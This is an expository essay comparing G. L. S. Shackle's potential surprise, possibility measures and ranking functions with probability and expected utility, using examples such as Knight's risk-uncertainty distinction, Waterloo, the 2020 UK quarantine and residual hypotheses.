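# Potential surprise, possibility theory and ranking functions as ways to represent uncertainty without probabilities

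## What it means to measure uncertainty without probabilities

Potential surprise, possibility theory and ranking functions are three ways to grade uncertainty without probabilities. Each gives a number to a statement such as "the bridge will hold" or "the government will fall this year". The number measures how strongly a person disbelieves the statement or, on a reversed scale, how little speaks against it, rather than how likely it is. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed potential surprise in 1949 for decisions that come only once. The other two came out of computer science and philosophy some decades later, with nearly the same mathematics. All three differ from probability in the rule for combining alternatives.

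### Probability and expected utility

The usual axioms of probability are short. Huber, in *Belief and Degrees of Belief*, gives them as follows: no probability is negative; the set of all possibilities has probability 1; and when A and B exclude each other,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

A measure that obeys this last rule is additive. P(A) and P(not A) must therefore sum to 1, so raising one lowers the other.

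The probability axioms don't specify what the numbers mean. On the frequency reading, the probability of an event is the share of trials in which it occurs, if the trials go on long enough. On the personal reading, it is the strength of one person's belief. Huber describes a common way to measure this, which is to find the highest price the person would pay for a bet that returns 1 euro if the event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who would pay up to 52 cents for a bet on sunshine in Vienna tomorrow has a personal probability of 0.52 for it. The price is only a gauge of the belief, since she may happily stake five euros at those odds but refuse to stake half a million, without having changed her mind about the weather. The personal reading is important for one-off decisions because it applies to events that have no frequency, such as a single election or a single war. People still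 have opinions about such events and can name prices for bets on them.

Probabilities guide choice by way of expected utility, the average value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Utility is a number for how much the chooser cares about an outcome. Suppose a manufacturer is thinking of enlarging her works. Success would be worth 100 to her, failure −80, and leaving things as they are 0. If she gives success a probability of 0.6, the expected utility of enlarging is

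0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−80) = 60 − 32 = 28,

and she should build. If she gives it 0.4, the sum comes to 40 − 48 = −8, and she should not. The break-even point lies at 80/180, or about 0.44. The theory always delivers an answer, then, but here the answer hangs on which side of 0.44 her probability falls. Even the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who invented ranking functions, grants that nothing else matches this theory as an account of choice; Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, calls it "the unmatched paradigm".

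Some critics doubt that an average is the right guide to a single decision. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, objects that an expected number of pandemic deaths is an average over infinitely many similar pandemics, while a government faces one pandemic with one death toll. This objection is stronger against the frequency reading of probability than against the personal one. The statistician Leonard Savage gave expected utility its standard personal form in 1954. He proved, without assuming a long run of repeated cases, that a person whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms chooses as though she were maximising an expected utility.

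### Chance, ignorance and Knight's uncertainty

Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatory uncertainty, named after the Latin word for a game of dice, comes from variation in the world. A fair die lands on different faces from roll to roll, however much anyone knows about dice. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge.

In *Modeling uncertain and vague knowledge in possibility and evidence theories*, the French computer scientists Didier Dubois and Henri Prade compare a coin about which a person knows nothing with a coin that she has flipped a million times and seen land heads half the time. She is equally unsure how either coin will land next, and may well give heads a probability of 0.5 for both. But she could learn a good deal about the first coin, which might turn out to be bent, from a few hundred flips, while she would learn almost nothing about the second from another million.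 The probability 0.5 alone doesn't show which of the two situations she is in.

The American economist Frank Knight had drawn a related distinction long before, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), based on how a person could arrive at a probability. Knight thought it would be ridiculous to experiment with a perfect die, since anyone can calculate the probability from its equal faces. Fire in a building doesn't allow such a calculation, so insurers count past fires among similar buildings. Champagne makers can likewise count burst bottles, and the share that bursts is so steady that the loss becomes a fixed cost, like wages. A manufacturer considering a large extension to his works can neither calculate a probability nor count similar cases, since his situation is nearly unique. He forms an estimate and perhaps also estimates how far to trust it. Knight called the measurable cases "risk"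 and the manufacturer's case "uncertainty", and economists still speak of Knightian uncertainty.

It is hard to tell how far Knight meant to move away from probability. He saw that businessmen do express their confidence as a fraction, and he reluctantly called such estimates a third type of probability. Spohn guesses that he used the word because he had no other model of uncertainty. Knight also conceded that when only one isolated case is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable, because the person feels towards an estimate as towards any other odds. He found it hard to imagine a sensible person treating a case as wholly isolated, except in a decision that stakes the person's whole fortune or life. The concession therefore applies most fully to the decisions for which Shackle thought probability least suitable. Anyone who proposes a different measure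 for these decisions has to show that it would change the choice, or explain why the difference is worth recording when it would not.

### Three outcomes and no information

Suppose a traveller hears that three candidates, A, B and C, are standing for mayor in a town she knows nothing about, and that exactly one will win. If she uses probabilities, she must divide a total of 1 among the three. She has no reason to favour any of them, so the natural split is 1/3 each. But then "B or C" has probability 2/3, so she is committed to saying that A is twice as likely to lose as to win, even though nothing she knows supports that.

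No other way of dividing the probability solves her problem. Huber points out that a probability of 1/6 for each face of a die makes "more than one spot" five times as probable as its negation, and that with more than two possibilities every assignment of probabilities favours some open proposition over its negation. Kwak, in *A Functional Representation of Potential Surprise Ordering*, reports Shackle's argument that additivity prevents her from treating each candidate as equally likely to win or not, because three probabilities of 1/2 add up to 3/2. The even split also depends on how she lists the candidates. If she learns that "C" was a party with two candidates, and now divides the probability evenly among four people, A's probability drops from 1/3 to 1/4 although she has learnt nothing about A.

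Dubois and Prade give a more troubling example, from a horse race. Someone who has no idea whether horse 4 will win gives it a probability of 0.5. He also has no idea whether an even-numbered horse will win, so he gives that 0.5 too. But horse 4 is itself even-numbered, so the probability that some other even-numbered horse wins is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. He meant to express only ignorance, but his probabilities imply that horses 2 and 6 are certain to lose. He could avoid this by finding out how many horses are running and dividing his probability among them. Dubois and Prade accept this solution for dice, which are known to have six faces, but they object that experts who supply a computer program with knowledge often have no complete list of possibilities.

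Now let the traveller grade surprise instead. She asks of each candidate how surprised she would be if that candidate won, on a scale that runs from zero, for what seems perfectly possible, to a maximum for what she judges impossible. Nobody's victory would surprise her, so A, B and C all get zero. "B or C" gets zero as well, which means that "A loses" stands exactly level with "A wins". If a fourth candidate turns up, that candidate gets zero too and the other three stay where they were. Derbyshire stresses this freedom: a person can disbelieve as many rival outcomes as she likes, each to whatever degree, because the degrees need not sum to anything. (She cannot disbelieve every outcome on a complete list, since one of them will happen.)

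A second traveller knows that the town picks its mayor by a fair lottery among the three, so she is right to assign a probability of 1/3 to each and 2/3 to "B or C". If both travellers report probabilities, they give the same numbers. If the first instead reports zero on a surprise scale for each candidate, while the second reports probabilities of 1/3, anyone can see which of them knows something.

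A surprise scale can represent ignorance, but not chances that a person knows to be equal. No result of a fair lottery would surprise the second traveller either, so she too would have to assign zero to all three outcomes. "B or C" would then get the same value as "A", although it is twice as likely. Anyone who wants to represent both ignorance and known chances needs probability alongside the surprise scale, or a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Shackle kept both surprise and probability; Spohn notes that he divided variables into two kinds and used probability for one of them.

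### Three measures with one rule

In *Expectation in Economics* (1949, second edition 1952), Shackle described expectation as an act of imagination in which a person pictures situations, gives them future dates, and places each on a scale of belief. Earl and Littleboy (2014), in *Potential Surprise and Choice*, recall how bold the book was, because it rejected both using probabilities as weights in a decision and adding up scores across rival outcomes. In 1978 Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic (a logic in which statements can be true to a degree), proposed possibility measures, which Dubois and Prade developed into a general theory in a 1988 book. Spohn published ranking functions the same year and noticed only later that his main axiom was already in Shackle's work.

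Scholars disagree about whether Shackle was responding to Knight. Zappia and Basili, in *Shackle versus Savage*, connect Shackle's rejection of probability with Knight's definition of uncertainty. Spohn calls the two men's work obviously unrelated and points out that Shackle's 1949 book mentions Knight only once, in a footnote. That is good evidence that Knight had little influence on Shackle, but it does not show that they were working on different problems, and they plainly agreed that important decisions are unique.

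The rule that the three measures share is that "A or B" is as surprising as the less surprising of the two. If s stands for the degree of surprise, then

s(A or B) = min{s(A), s(B)}.

Suppose that, on a scale of surprise from 0 to 10, rain tomorrow gets 0, snow 6 and hail 8. Shackle's rule gives "snow or hail" the lower of its two values, 6. It is hard to dispute that "snow or hail" can be no more surprising than snow alone, since it is true whenever it snows. But people can disagree with Shackle that it is also no less surprising, which means that the possibility of hail makes no difference. Under his rule, if a hundred rival outcomes each get 6, the statement that one of them will happen also gets 6. Probabilities add up, so a hundred rival outcomes with a probability of 0.005 each have a combined probability of one half. Spohn judges that Shackle argued at length only for the weaker claim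 that a proposition and its negation cannot both be surprising, and hardly at all for the full rule.

The scales differ in direction and in grain:

| | Potential surprise | Possibility measure | Ranking function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | zero to a maximum | 0 to 1 | whole numbers from 0, and infinity |
| Perfectly possible | zero | 1 | 0 |
| Impossible | the maximum | 0 | infinity |
| Value of "A or B" | the smaller of the two | the larger of the two | the smaller of the two |

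A possibility measure reverses a surprise scale. If the maximum surprise is 1, the possibility of a statement is 1 minus its surprise. The surprise of "A or B" is the smaller of the surprises of A and B, so its possibility is the larger of their possibilities.

The three theories differ more in how they handle new evidence. A person who learns something needs conditional values, which are the degrees that propositions have once she takes another proposition as true. Shackle tried several rules for conditional values and, on Spohn's account, never settled on one. Possibility theory has two competing definitions, and ranking theory has one, which uses subtraction.

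The three theories also had different purposes. Shackle wanted to know how people in business make decisions. Zadeh, Dubois and Prade wanted computers to be able to reason with vague and incomplete information, such as a report that someone is tall. Spohn wanted a theory of what a person believes outright and how those beliefs change as evidence arrives. Only Shackle started from the problem of choice, but degrees of surprise alone are not enough to decide what to do. The manufacturer with her 0.6 needed only one line of arithmetic to get from her uncertainty to a decision. The question is whether she could also reach a decision using any of the three measures, and whether she would choose better than with a precise probability when the decision comes only once and can't be reversed. A further question is which of these representations, if any, would suit an AI system that had to make such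 a choice with consequences for the whole world.

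## Decisions that destroy their own conditions

Nobody can predict the next throw of a die, but anyone who throws it 6,000 times can expect about 1,000 sixes. Shackle (1970) based his case against probability on this contrast in *Expectation, Enterprise and Profit*, a textbook that restates the theory of his earlier books. He argued that a probability is knowledge about a whole series of throws and gives us no definite knowledge about any single throw. He then pointed to decisions that belong to no series.

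### Divisible, seriable and crucial experiments

Shackle used the word "experiment" for any action with an uncertain result. A divisible experiment is a set of many similar trials whose results somebody pools, such as 6,000 throws of a die or a long production run that a factory checks for faults. If one part in fifty is faulty month after month, the manager can expect about 200 faulty parts in the next 10,000. The average is useful to her because she will receive the whole batch.

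A seriable experiment is a single event that someone can group with others like it. A house fire happens to a household once, if at all, and the household can't spread the loss over a thousand other homes, but an insurer can. Shackle observed that the yearly number of accidents per thousand policyholders is often fairly stable, so the insurer knows roughly what it will pay out. The householder can then exchange a possible total loss for a certain small one, the premium.

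A crucial experiment cannot belong to a series of repeated trials, because carrying it out destroys the circumstances that made it possible. By "crucial" Shackle meant "a parting of the ways". His best-known example is Waterloo, from his 1955 collection *Uncertainty in Economics and Other Reflections*, in a passage that Earl and Littleboy quote in their biography *G.L.S. Shackle*. Napoleon could not fight the battle a hundred times in the hope that the Prussians would arrive too late in some proportion of cases. If he had won, he would not have needed to fight it again for a long time, and after losing he had no means to.

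In his business example, a firm builds a plant that uses a new technique. The plant costs a large part of the firm's resources, and the firm can build one only once in twenty years. It has no record of even a few similar cases. Once the plant is running, rivals find out whether the technique works, and this can't be undone. Success may lead to a vast expansion, and failure may ruin the firm. If it ever builds a second plant, both the firm and its market will have changed by then.

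Whether a decision is crucial depends on who is deciding. Shackle allowed that an experiment can be crucial for one firm but not for a large group of firms, and that the very largest companies may be able to pool their own investments. Derbyshire argues in *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* that no pooling, even across many people or organisations, can absorb a crucial decision. Shackle's version seems better because it explains how a fire can be a catastrophe for the household and a routine claim for the insurer, although some decisions, such as Napoleon's, cannot be insured.

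### What a frequency tells someone who chooses once

Shackle compared a probability for a single trial to a racing tipster's choice of horse. When the horse loses, nobody's system of knowledge collapses, whereas only 300 sixes in 6,000 throws would mean that something was badly wrong with the die or the records. He was right that one result can hardly refute a probability, but the probability can still be useful to someone who chooses only once. A patient choosing between an operation that kills one patient in a hundred and one that kills thirty in a hundred will have only one operation, and she has an excellent reason to prefer the safer one. Shackle partly conceded this when he wrote that it may be silly to ignore the expert and back a long-odds outsider.

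Shackle had a better point about ruin. He argued that long odds against a fire do not satisfy a householder, because the fire would be a disaster for him in particular. But expected utility theory can account for this through the utilities it assigns to outcomes. Suppose a man has £220,000, including a house worth £200,000, and the chance of fire this year is 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that his utility is the logarithm of his wealth, so each extra pound matters less to him than the last. His average loss is £200, but he would pay up to about £527 for full insurance. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, he would pay only about £53, so the odds still matter to his decision even though the fire would be just as disastrous.

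Ruin weakens one common defence of averaging, that gains and losses even out in the long run. Knight pointed out that, when people know the odds, it makes no difference whether they place all their wagers in one kind of game or each in a different game. A person who makes many unlike decisions can therefore still rely on averages. But someone who stakes everything and loses has no later decisions in which to recover, so if she ought to maximise expected utility, it must be for some other reason.

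### Unrepeatable, irreversible, unforeseeable

Writers on Shackle often fail to distinguish between several properties of crucial decisions, such as uniqueness and irreversibility. Kwak, in *A critical reinterpretation of Shacklean decision theory*, describes economic decisions as almost always "unique and irreversible" when explaining why objective probability loses its meaning for them. Derbyshire uses the example of Royal Dutch Shell's decision to reduce its capacity before the oil crises of the 1970s. He argues that Shell could not test the decision in a series of trials and that oil-refining capacity is hard to raise or lower. But a decision can have one of these properties without the other. Breaking an egg is irreversible, but a cook can do it again with another egg. A shop that cuts its prices on the day of a coronation can't repeat the experiment, but it can restore the prices the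 next morning.

If nobody can repeat a decision, nobody can collect frequencies for it. This is a serious obstacle for anyone who defines probability as a frequency, but not for anyone who uses personal probability. Records of roughly similar cases may still help the frequentist.

Irreversibility affects what the options are worth. An option that leaves others open has extra value because the chooser can still act on what she learns later. She needs probabilities to calculate that extra value, and irreversibility does not prevent her from having them.

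The remaining claim is that a crucial decision changes which futures are possible. In a 1961 passage quoted in *The Kaleidic Economics of G.L.S. Shackle*, Shackle wrote that a person who decides destroys any possibility of using knowledge of the past, however complete, to predict what follows. Taken literally, this would make potential surprise as useless to the chooser as probability, because she would have no basis for judging one result more surprising than another. The claim also would not be specific to crucial decisions, since Latsis (2015), in *Shackle on time, uncertainty and process*, reads Shackle as holding that a person changes what can happen next whenever she chooses, because she settles on one of the several futures she has pictured.

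The claim is more plausible when applied to outside observers. If choices are free in Shackle's sense, no observer can work out in advance what Napoleon will do. But Napoleon doesn't need to predict his own choice. He can consider what might happen if he fights and if he withdraws, and form a separate set of probabilities for each. This method fails only when he can't describe what might happen. A new technique or a war can produce outcomes that nobody had thought of, and a person can't give a probability to a particular outcome she has never thought of.

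This is the property that matters for personal probability, and it is not necessarily connected with repetition. Doctors prescribed thalidomide many thousands of times before anyone recognised that it caused birth defects.

### The British quarantine of 2020

Derbyshire's 2026 article applies the idea of a crucial decision to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. When the virus reached the UK in early 2020, the government first tried to model its spread instead of imposing a strict quarantine at once. Critics blame the modelling for a delay of two weeks. The models underestimated R, the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect, so cases doubled faster than the government expected. By the time the government imposed a quarantine, infections had multiplied and the chance to contain the outbreak with little harm had gone. Derbyshire therefore considers the delay a crucial experiment.

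He cites an estimate that a quarantine one week earlier would have saved 23,000 lives, and infers that, because the virus spread exponentially, the two-week delay may have caused many more than 50,000 deaths. But exponential growth implies a smaller total, because the last week of a delay adds the most infections. Suppose that infections double every week and that total deaths are proportional to infections on the day quarantine begins. If starting one week earlier saves 23,000 lives, starting two weeks earlier saves 11,500 more, or 34,500 in all. At any steady rate of growth, the total stays below 46,000. The delay was still disastrous on these figures, but they don't support his estimate of more than 50,000 deaths.

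Derbyshire blames "E[X]-based thinking", the habit of basing decisions on expected values. He argues that at the start of the pandemic there was no way to know whether the estimate of R was accurate, and no reason to think that R would stay the same. Potential surprise would have directed attention to the best and worst cases, and might have led the government to act at once.

But his description of the evidence is also a good argument for a wide probability distribution. Suppose that a planner considers doubling times of three days and seven days equally likely. If she simply plans for five days, the midpoint, she expects infections to grow about sevenfold over a two-week delay, since 2^(14/5) ≈ 7. If she keeps both possibilities, she gets

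½ × 2^(14/3) + ½ × 2^(14/7) ≈ ½ × 25 + ½ × 4 ≈ 15.

The average growth is about twice the growth at the average doubling time, because infections grow so much more in the fast case than in the middle one. Suppose that harm is proportional to infections and that, given the burden of a quarantine, waiting is worthwhile only if infections will grow less than tenfold. She would wait if she used the point estimate, but act if she maximized expected utility over the wide distribution. Taking account of what she will learn gives her a further reason to act, because she can lift a quarantine after two weeks if the virus proves slow, but she can't undo infections if it proves fast.

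With a threshold of twenty instead of ten, she would wait. Her decision depends on how she values the economic and social losses, and the same would be true for a follower of Shackle. Derbyshire mentions falls in national output of 10 or 20 per cent as possible results of a strict quarantine, and a minister who focused on the worst of these could have delayed as the government did. The case is therefore a strong reason not to trust a single doubtful number, but it gives almost no reason to reject probability.

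Derbyshire could still make a psychological argument, that people who think in probabilities may tend not to form wide distributions in the first place. He reports a randomised trial in which he and his colleagues tested an exercise in imagining future scenarios. Participants gave less extreme values when asked for ones that were "extreme, yet still probable" than when asked for surprising ones. He doesn't present this as a direct test of Shackle's theory, but it is a good reason to ask experts about surprise when collecting their forecasts. An analyst could then put probabilities on the wider range that results.

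### Probability without repetition

The main reply to Shackle is that a probability needn't refer to a series of trials. Svetlova and van Elst (2014), in *Decision-Theoretic Approaches to Non-Knowledge in Economics*, trace this idea to the British philosopher Frank Ramsey (1931) and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1937), who both derived a person's probabilities from her willingness to bet.

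The method works for Shackle's once-in-twenty-years plant. The manager chooses between two tickets for the same holiday. One wins if the plant makes a profit, and the other wins if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. With 10 red balls in the urn she prefers the plant ticket, and with 90 she prefers the urn ticket. If she is indifferent at 60, her probability that the plant will make a profit is 0.6. Neither the plant nor the draw has to be repeated. Even the urn doesn't require long-run frequencies, as long as she would just as soon bet on any one ball as on any other.

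Savage's theory turns such probabilities into a choice. The manager lists the possible states of the world, meaning the ways in which matters outside her control might stand. Each act a leads to some result in each state s, and she ranks the acts by their expected utility,

V(a) = Σ P(s) × U(result of a in s),

where P is her probability and U her utility. One of the conditions on preferences from which Savage derived this rule, the sure-thing principle, is that if she would rather build supposing that the government falls, and would also rather build supposing that it survives, then she should prefer to build while she doesn't know which will happen. None of his conditions mentions repetition. So a person who can be ruined by a single decision does have a reason to maximise expected utility, provided that she accepts the conditions.

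Shackle never really answered this. In 1970 he was still asking whether a subjective probability refers to some future series of recordable repetitions and, if not, what it means, although Ramsey's answer had been in print for almost forty years. According to Derbyshire, who draws on Earl and Littleboy, Shackle seems not even to have noticed the subjective approach while it was developing. Zappia (2014), who studied Shackle's correspondence, writes instead that Shackle refused to comprehend that his critics held this new view. In the same 1970 passage, though, Shackle wrote that he objected to probabilities for their "distributional character", not for being subjective. Probabilities share out a fixed total among the hypotheses on a list, and he thought the list was never complete. That objection would apply equally to decisions people make every day.

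Some economists distrust the bets themselves. *Radical uncertainty*, an essay from SUERF, a European forum on money and finance, notes that nobody runs a forward market in air tickets to Paris for a day in 2030 conditional on fine weather. On this view, people cope with an unknown future more by telling stories and pooling knowledge than by betting. This is probably right as a description of behaviour, but the manager can prefer one of two tickets even if nobody sells them.

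Crucial decisions cause a worse problem for the method. A holiday may be worth much less to the manager if her firm has just collapsed. If so, her choice between the tickets reflects her feelings about holidays in hard times as well as her belief about the plant. Savage's theory assumes that a prize is worth the same to her in every state, which is doubtful when one of the states is ruin. This makes her probability harder to measure, although it doesn't show that she has none.

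Derbyshire grants that a person may be able to assign a subjective probability to a unique event, but he argues that such a probability rests on present knowledge, whereas Shackle's theory encourages people to imagine new possibilities. But potential surprise rests on present knowledge too, since the question Derbyshire recommends is how surprised a person would be by an outcome if she still saw the world as she does now. Imagining more outcomes is good advice under either theory, and it comes before assigning a probability or a degree of surprise.

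### Small worlds

Savage set a limit to his own theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He took the proverb "look before you leap" to its logical extreme, where a person would have to choose a single plan for the rest of her life in light of every possible state of the world. He thought this ridiculous, and believed that people couldn't even plan a picnic that way. They have to work with what he called small worlds, which are simplified lists of states that leave out most distinctions. He had no complete rules for choosing a good small world and regarded the choice as a matter of judgement and experience.

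A short list of outcomes can cover every possibility, as "the plant makes a profit" and "the plant makes no profit" do. So the difficulty with the small world isn't quite that it assumes unknown outcomes are negligible, as Derbyshire holds. Probabilities can likewise be assigned to groups of possible courses of events, as physicists do when they model the random path of a particle. Shackle's argument to mathematicians, that the possible courses outnumber the real numbers and so cannot all receive probabilities, therefore fails.

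The difficulty is in judging how good or bad each group is. "No profit" covers a mild disappointment, bankruptcy, and things the manager has never imagined, and she must give it one utility. In early 2020, "the outbreak is contained" and "the outbreak is not contained" also covered every case. But a larger share of patients turned out to need intensive care than the early evidence had implied, so anyone who used that evidence to assign a utility to the second outcome would have underestimated how bad it was, even if they had its probability exactly right.

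Small worlds are also harder to build when the decision affects what follows. Savage's states must not depend on the act, so each state has to specify what would happen under every option. With five possible dates for starting a quarantine and ten bands for the number of deaths, that makes 100,000 (10⁵) states. Later versions of the theory use the probability of each result given each act, which takes only 50 numbers in this example. The calculation is then manageable, but someone still has to think of the bands and describe what each would be like.

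So the only part of Shackle's argument that survives is the doubt about whether people can describe the consequences of a crucial decision well enough to weigh them. Giving up probability doesn't remove that doubt. Svetlova and van Elst observe that many theories that reject a single additive probability, including some that use possibility measures, still assume a complete list of states. Shackle believed his own measure could do without one, because a person can add a residual hypothesis, "something not on my list", without taking anything away from the possibilities she has already judged.

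## Measuring potential surprise and leaving room for the unforeseen

Shackle first published rules for potential surprise in 1949. In *Decision, Order and Time in Human Affairs* (1961) he turned them into seventeen numbered propositions, nine he assumed and eight he derived. Derbyshire reprints these almost word for word. Shackle uses "hypothesis" to mean any suggested answer to any question. Rival hypotheses are mutually exclusive answers to the same question.

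Most of the list follows from three lines that Spohn gives in modern notation. If y(A) is the potential surprise of A, then

y(everything) = 0,

y(impossible) = the maximum,

y(A or B) = min{y(A), y(B)}.

"Everything" is the statement that one possibility or another will come true, which can't surprise anyone. "Impossible" is a statement that would be false whichever possibility came true.

It follows that, for any A, at least one of y(A) and y(not A) must be zero. The statement "A or not A" covers everything, so its surprise is zero, and by the third line its surprise is also the smaller of y(A) and y(not A). A person who would be surprised by rain tomorrow can't also be surprised by a dry day, though she may well be surprised by neither. By the same reasoning, at least one hypothesis in any complete list of rivals must have zero surprise.

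### Belief as surprise at the opposite

As Kwak explains, zero surprise means only that a person knows of nothing that would prevent a hypothesis from coming true, not that she is highly confident it will. Shackle therefore described belief with two numbers, the surprise of the hypothesis and the surprise of its opposite. A person believes A to the degree that she would be surprised if A turned out false, which is y(not A).

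Suppose a manager grades four hypotheses about what her main competitor will do this year, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Assume for now that these hypotheses cover every possibility.

| The competitor | Surprise | Surprise at the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| holds its prices | 0 | 3 |
| cuts its prices | 3 | 0 |
| raises its prices | 6 | 0 |
| closes down | 9 | 0 |

The opposite of "holds" is "cuts, raises or closes down", which has a surprise of min{3, 6, 9} = 3. The opposites of the other three hypotheses all include "holds", so they have zero surprise. The manager therefore believes to degree 3 that the competitor will hold its prices, and she doesn't believe any of the other three hypotheses. She also believes to degree 9 that it won't close down, and to degree 6 that it will either hold or cut its prices, because only a price rise or a closure would prove her wrong, and min{6, 9} = 6.

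Her belief in a hypothesis is as strong as her disbelief in its most credible rival. She can't believe two rivals at once, since believing one means she would be surprised if the other turned out to be true. If she finds two rivals equally credible, she believes neither.

According to Derbyshire, how strongly a person disbelieves one possibility doesn't affect how strongly she disbelieves any other, but this is true of many changes, not all. The manager can lower "closes down" from 9 to 7 and leave the other three surprises alone. But if she learns that the competitor can't possibly hold its prices, and raises "holds" to 10, she has to lower at least one of the others to zero. Beliefs depend on one another even more. If she hears that the competitor has found a cheaper supplier, and lowers "cuts" from 3 to 0, she no longer believes that it will hold its prices, even though her surprise for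 "holds" is still zero.

It isn't clear what the numbers measure. According to Spohn, Shackle claimed that potential surprise has a ratio scale, like length, so one value can be twice another. His only procedure for measuring it relied on the smallest differences in anticipated surprise that a person can notice, and Spohn thinks that it remained in effect ordinal, meaning that only the order of the values matters. The rules above need only that order, because it determines which is "the smaller of the two". If the manager changed her grades from 0, 3, 6 and 9 to 0, 1, 2 and 9, every comparison would come out the same.

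This means she doesn't have to say how many times more surprising a price rise would be than a price cut. But if two of her advisers both report a surprise of 3, she can't tell whether they agree. If they reported probabilities instead, she could at least check whether both would pay the same amount, say 30 cents, for the same one-euro bet. Derbyshire nevertheless considers it a strength that potential surprise has no link to betting odds or balls in an urn.

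### Combining two questions

Now the manager asks whether her new plant will lose money this year. That depends on the competitor, so she grades how surprising a loss would be in each case. Under Shackle's rule, she takes the larger of the two surprises in each row, and then the smallest of these.

| The competitor | Surprise of this | Surprise of a loss if so | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
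| holds its prices | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| cuts its prices | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| raises its prices | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| closes down | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The surprise of a loss is therefore 3. If yᵢ is the surprise of the competitor's i-th course and zᵢ the surprise of a loss given that course,

y(loss) = minᵢ max{yᵢ, zᵢ}.

Each route to a loss is as surprising as its most surprising step, and the loss is as surprising as its least surprising route. The corresponding rule in probability theory multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each route, then adds the results for all the routes.

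Shackle's last theorem states that a person would be surprised, to some degree, if learning the answer to one question lowered her surprise at a given answer to another. In the example, the manager's surprise at a loss is now 3. Only a price cut by the competitor would lower it, to 2, and that cut would itself surprise her. If the competitor holds its prices, as she believes it will, her surprise at a loss rises to 7. The corresponding rule for probabilities is that a person's probability today must equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have tomorrow.

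Taking the larger number has an odd consequence, which is that further surprises cost nothing. Suppose that a disaster requires ten separate failures, and that each would have a surprise of 3 even after the earlier ones had happened. Shackle's rule gives all ten together a surprise of 3, the same as a single failure. If each had a probability of 0.1 instead, the probability of all ten would be one in ten billion. (Spohn's ranking functions avoid the problem by adding the degrees.)

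The rule also takes the conditional surprises in the third column as given, and it can't be used in reverse to find them. Suppose the manager gives 3 to both "cuts" and "cuts, and the plant makes a loss". Her surprise at a loss, given a cut, could then be anything from 0 to 3, because the larger of that number and her 3 for "cuts" would still be 3. Shackle never settled on a rule for conditional surprise or, as Spohn notes, even for "A and B". So a person who follows Shackle can describe what she disbelieves today but has no settled method for revising it when evidence arrives.

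### Room for what is not on the list

The competitor might do something else, such as buy the manager's only supplier. Risk analysts have the same difficulty. Derbyshire recalls that in the first full paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, in 1981, Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick imagined a critic who would never trust a list of scenarios because he worried about the ones nobody had thought of. They answered that the analyst could add an "other" category.

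Shackle had already proposed the same addition, his residual hypothesis. But he thought it worked only with a measure that isn't additive, and he called the idea that a residual is enough by itself an "insidious fallacy". Since probabilities must sum to 1, the residual must get a share of the total, and that share is hard to choose because the manager doesn't know what the residual contains. If she reserves too little, new possibilities will use up the reserve as she discovers them, and she will have to take probability away from hypotheses already on the list. Derbyshire worries that a potential disaster could lose probability this way, and with it the attention of policymakers.

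There is some evidence that people leave too little room for the unforeseen. Psychologists use the term catch-all underestimation bias for people's tendency to give a broad category less probability than they would give its parts if they considered each separately. In Derbyshire's example, a person gives "I will be delayed tomorrow" a lower probability than the total for getting up late, hitting traffic, meeting someone on the way, and so on. The example is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because several of these can happen on the same morning, so adding their probabilities overstates the chance of a delay. If she gives the three named causes 5, 8 and 4 per cent, the total is 17 per cent, but the probability of at least one is about 16 per cent if they are independent and could be as low as 8 per cent if they tend to occur together.

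Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published better evidence in 1978. They gave people a list of reasons a car might fail to start and asked what share of failures each one caused. Some of the lists left out several major causes. People with a shortened list attributed a larger share to "all other problems", but the increase was far smaller than the share that people with the full list gave to the missing causes.

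On a surprise scale, the manager doesn't have to reserve anything for possibilities she hasn't thought of. She can give this residual zero surprise. When it occurs to her that the competitor might buy her supplier, she gives that possibility its own degree and leaves the first four degrees unchanged.

Feduzi and Runde, in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns*, illustrate the Bayesian's difficulty with an urn. A woman is estimating the proportion of red balls in an urn that she believes contains only red and black ones. After drawing some of each, she draws a yellow ball. Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives each hypothesis H about the urn the new probability

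P(H given yellow) = P(yellow given H) × P(H) / P(yellow).

All her hypotheses ruled out yellow, so the right-hand side comes to 0/0. She has to make a new list of hypotheses and give them new probabilities, and do so again whenever another unexpected colour turns up.

A follower of Shackle who had given zero surprise to red, to black and to "some other colour" could add yellow to her list when she saw the yellow ball. She could do this because she had allowed for a third colour, and the Bayesian had not. If she had been equally sure that there were only two colours, she would have given "some other colour" the maximum surprise, which in Shackle's theory means absolute rejection, and she too would have been unable to account for the yellow ball. A Bayesian who had reserved 1 per cent for other colours could have accounted for it. The urn example is therefore a good argument against false certainty,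 but not against additivity. The Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley used the name Cromwell's rule for the advice never to assign a probability of exactly 0 or 1 to anything that logic leaves open.

The woman was also trying to estimate the proportion of red balls, and a surprise scale for colours doesn't help her with that. After 990 red balls in 1,000 draws, she may still regard red, black and yellow as perfectly possible on the next draw. She could instead grade hypotheses about the proportion, such as "more than 98 per cent of the balls are red". But to revise those grades after each draw, she would need the rule for conditional surprise that Shackle never settled.

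### The price of an open list

Shackle's measure has one advantage here. Someone who knows nothing about the residual can represent her ignorance accurately by giving it zero surprise, but not by giving it any single probability. However, giving it zero surprise also requires her to give up most of her beliefs.

Suppose the manager adds "something else" to her list with a surprise of zero. The opposite of "holds" is now "cuts, raises, closes down or does something else", and its surprise is min{3, 6, 9, 0} = 0. She no longer believes that the competitor will hold its prices, that it will "hold or cut", or even that it will do one of the four things she first listed, because "something else" wouldn't surprise her at all. She can still disbelieve particular hypotheses, such as "closes down", whose surprise stays at 9, but she can't have any positive belief about what the competitor will do.

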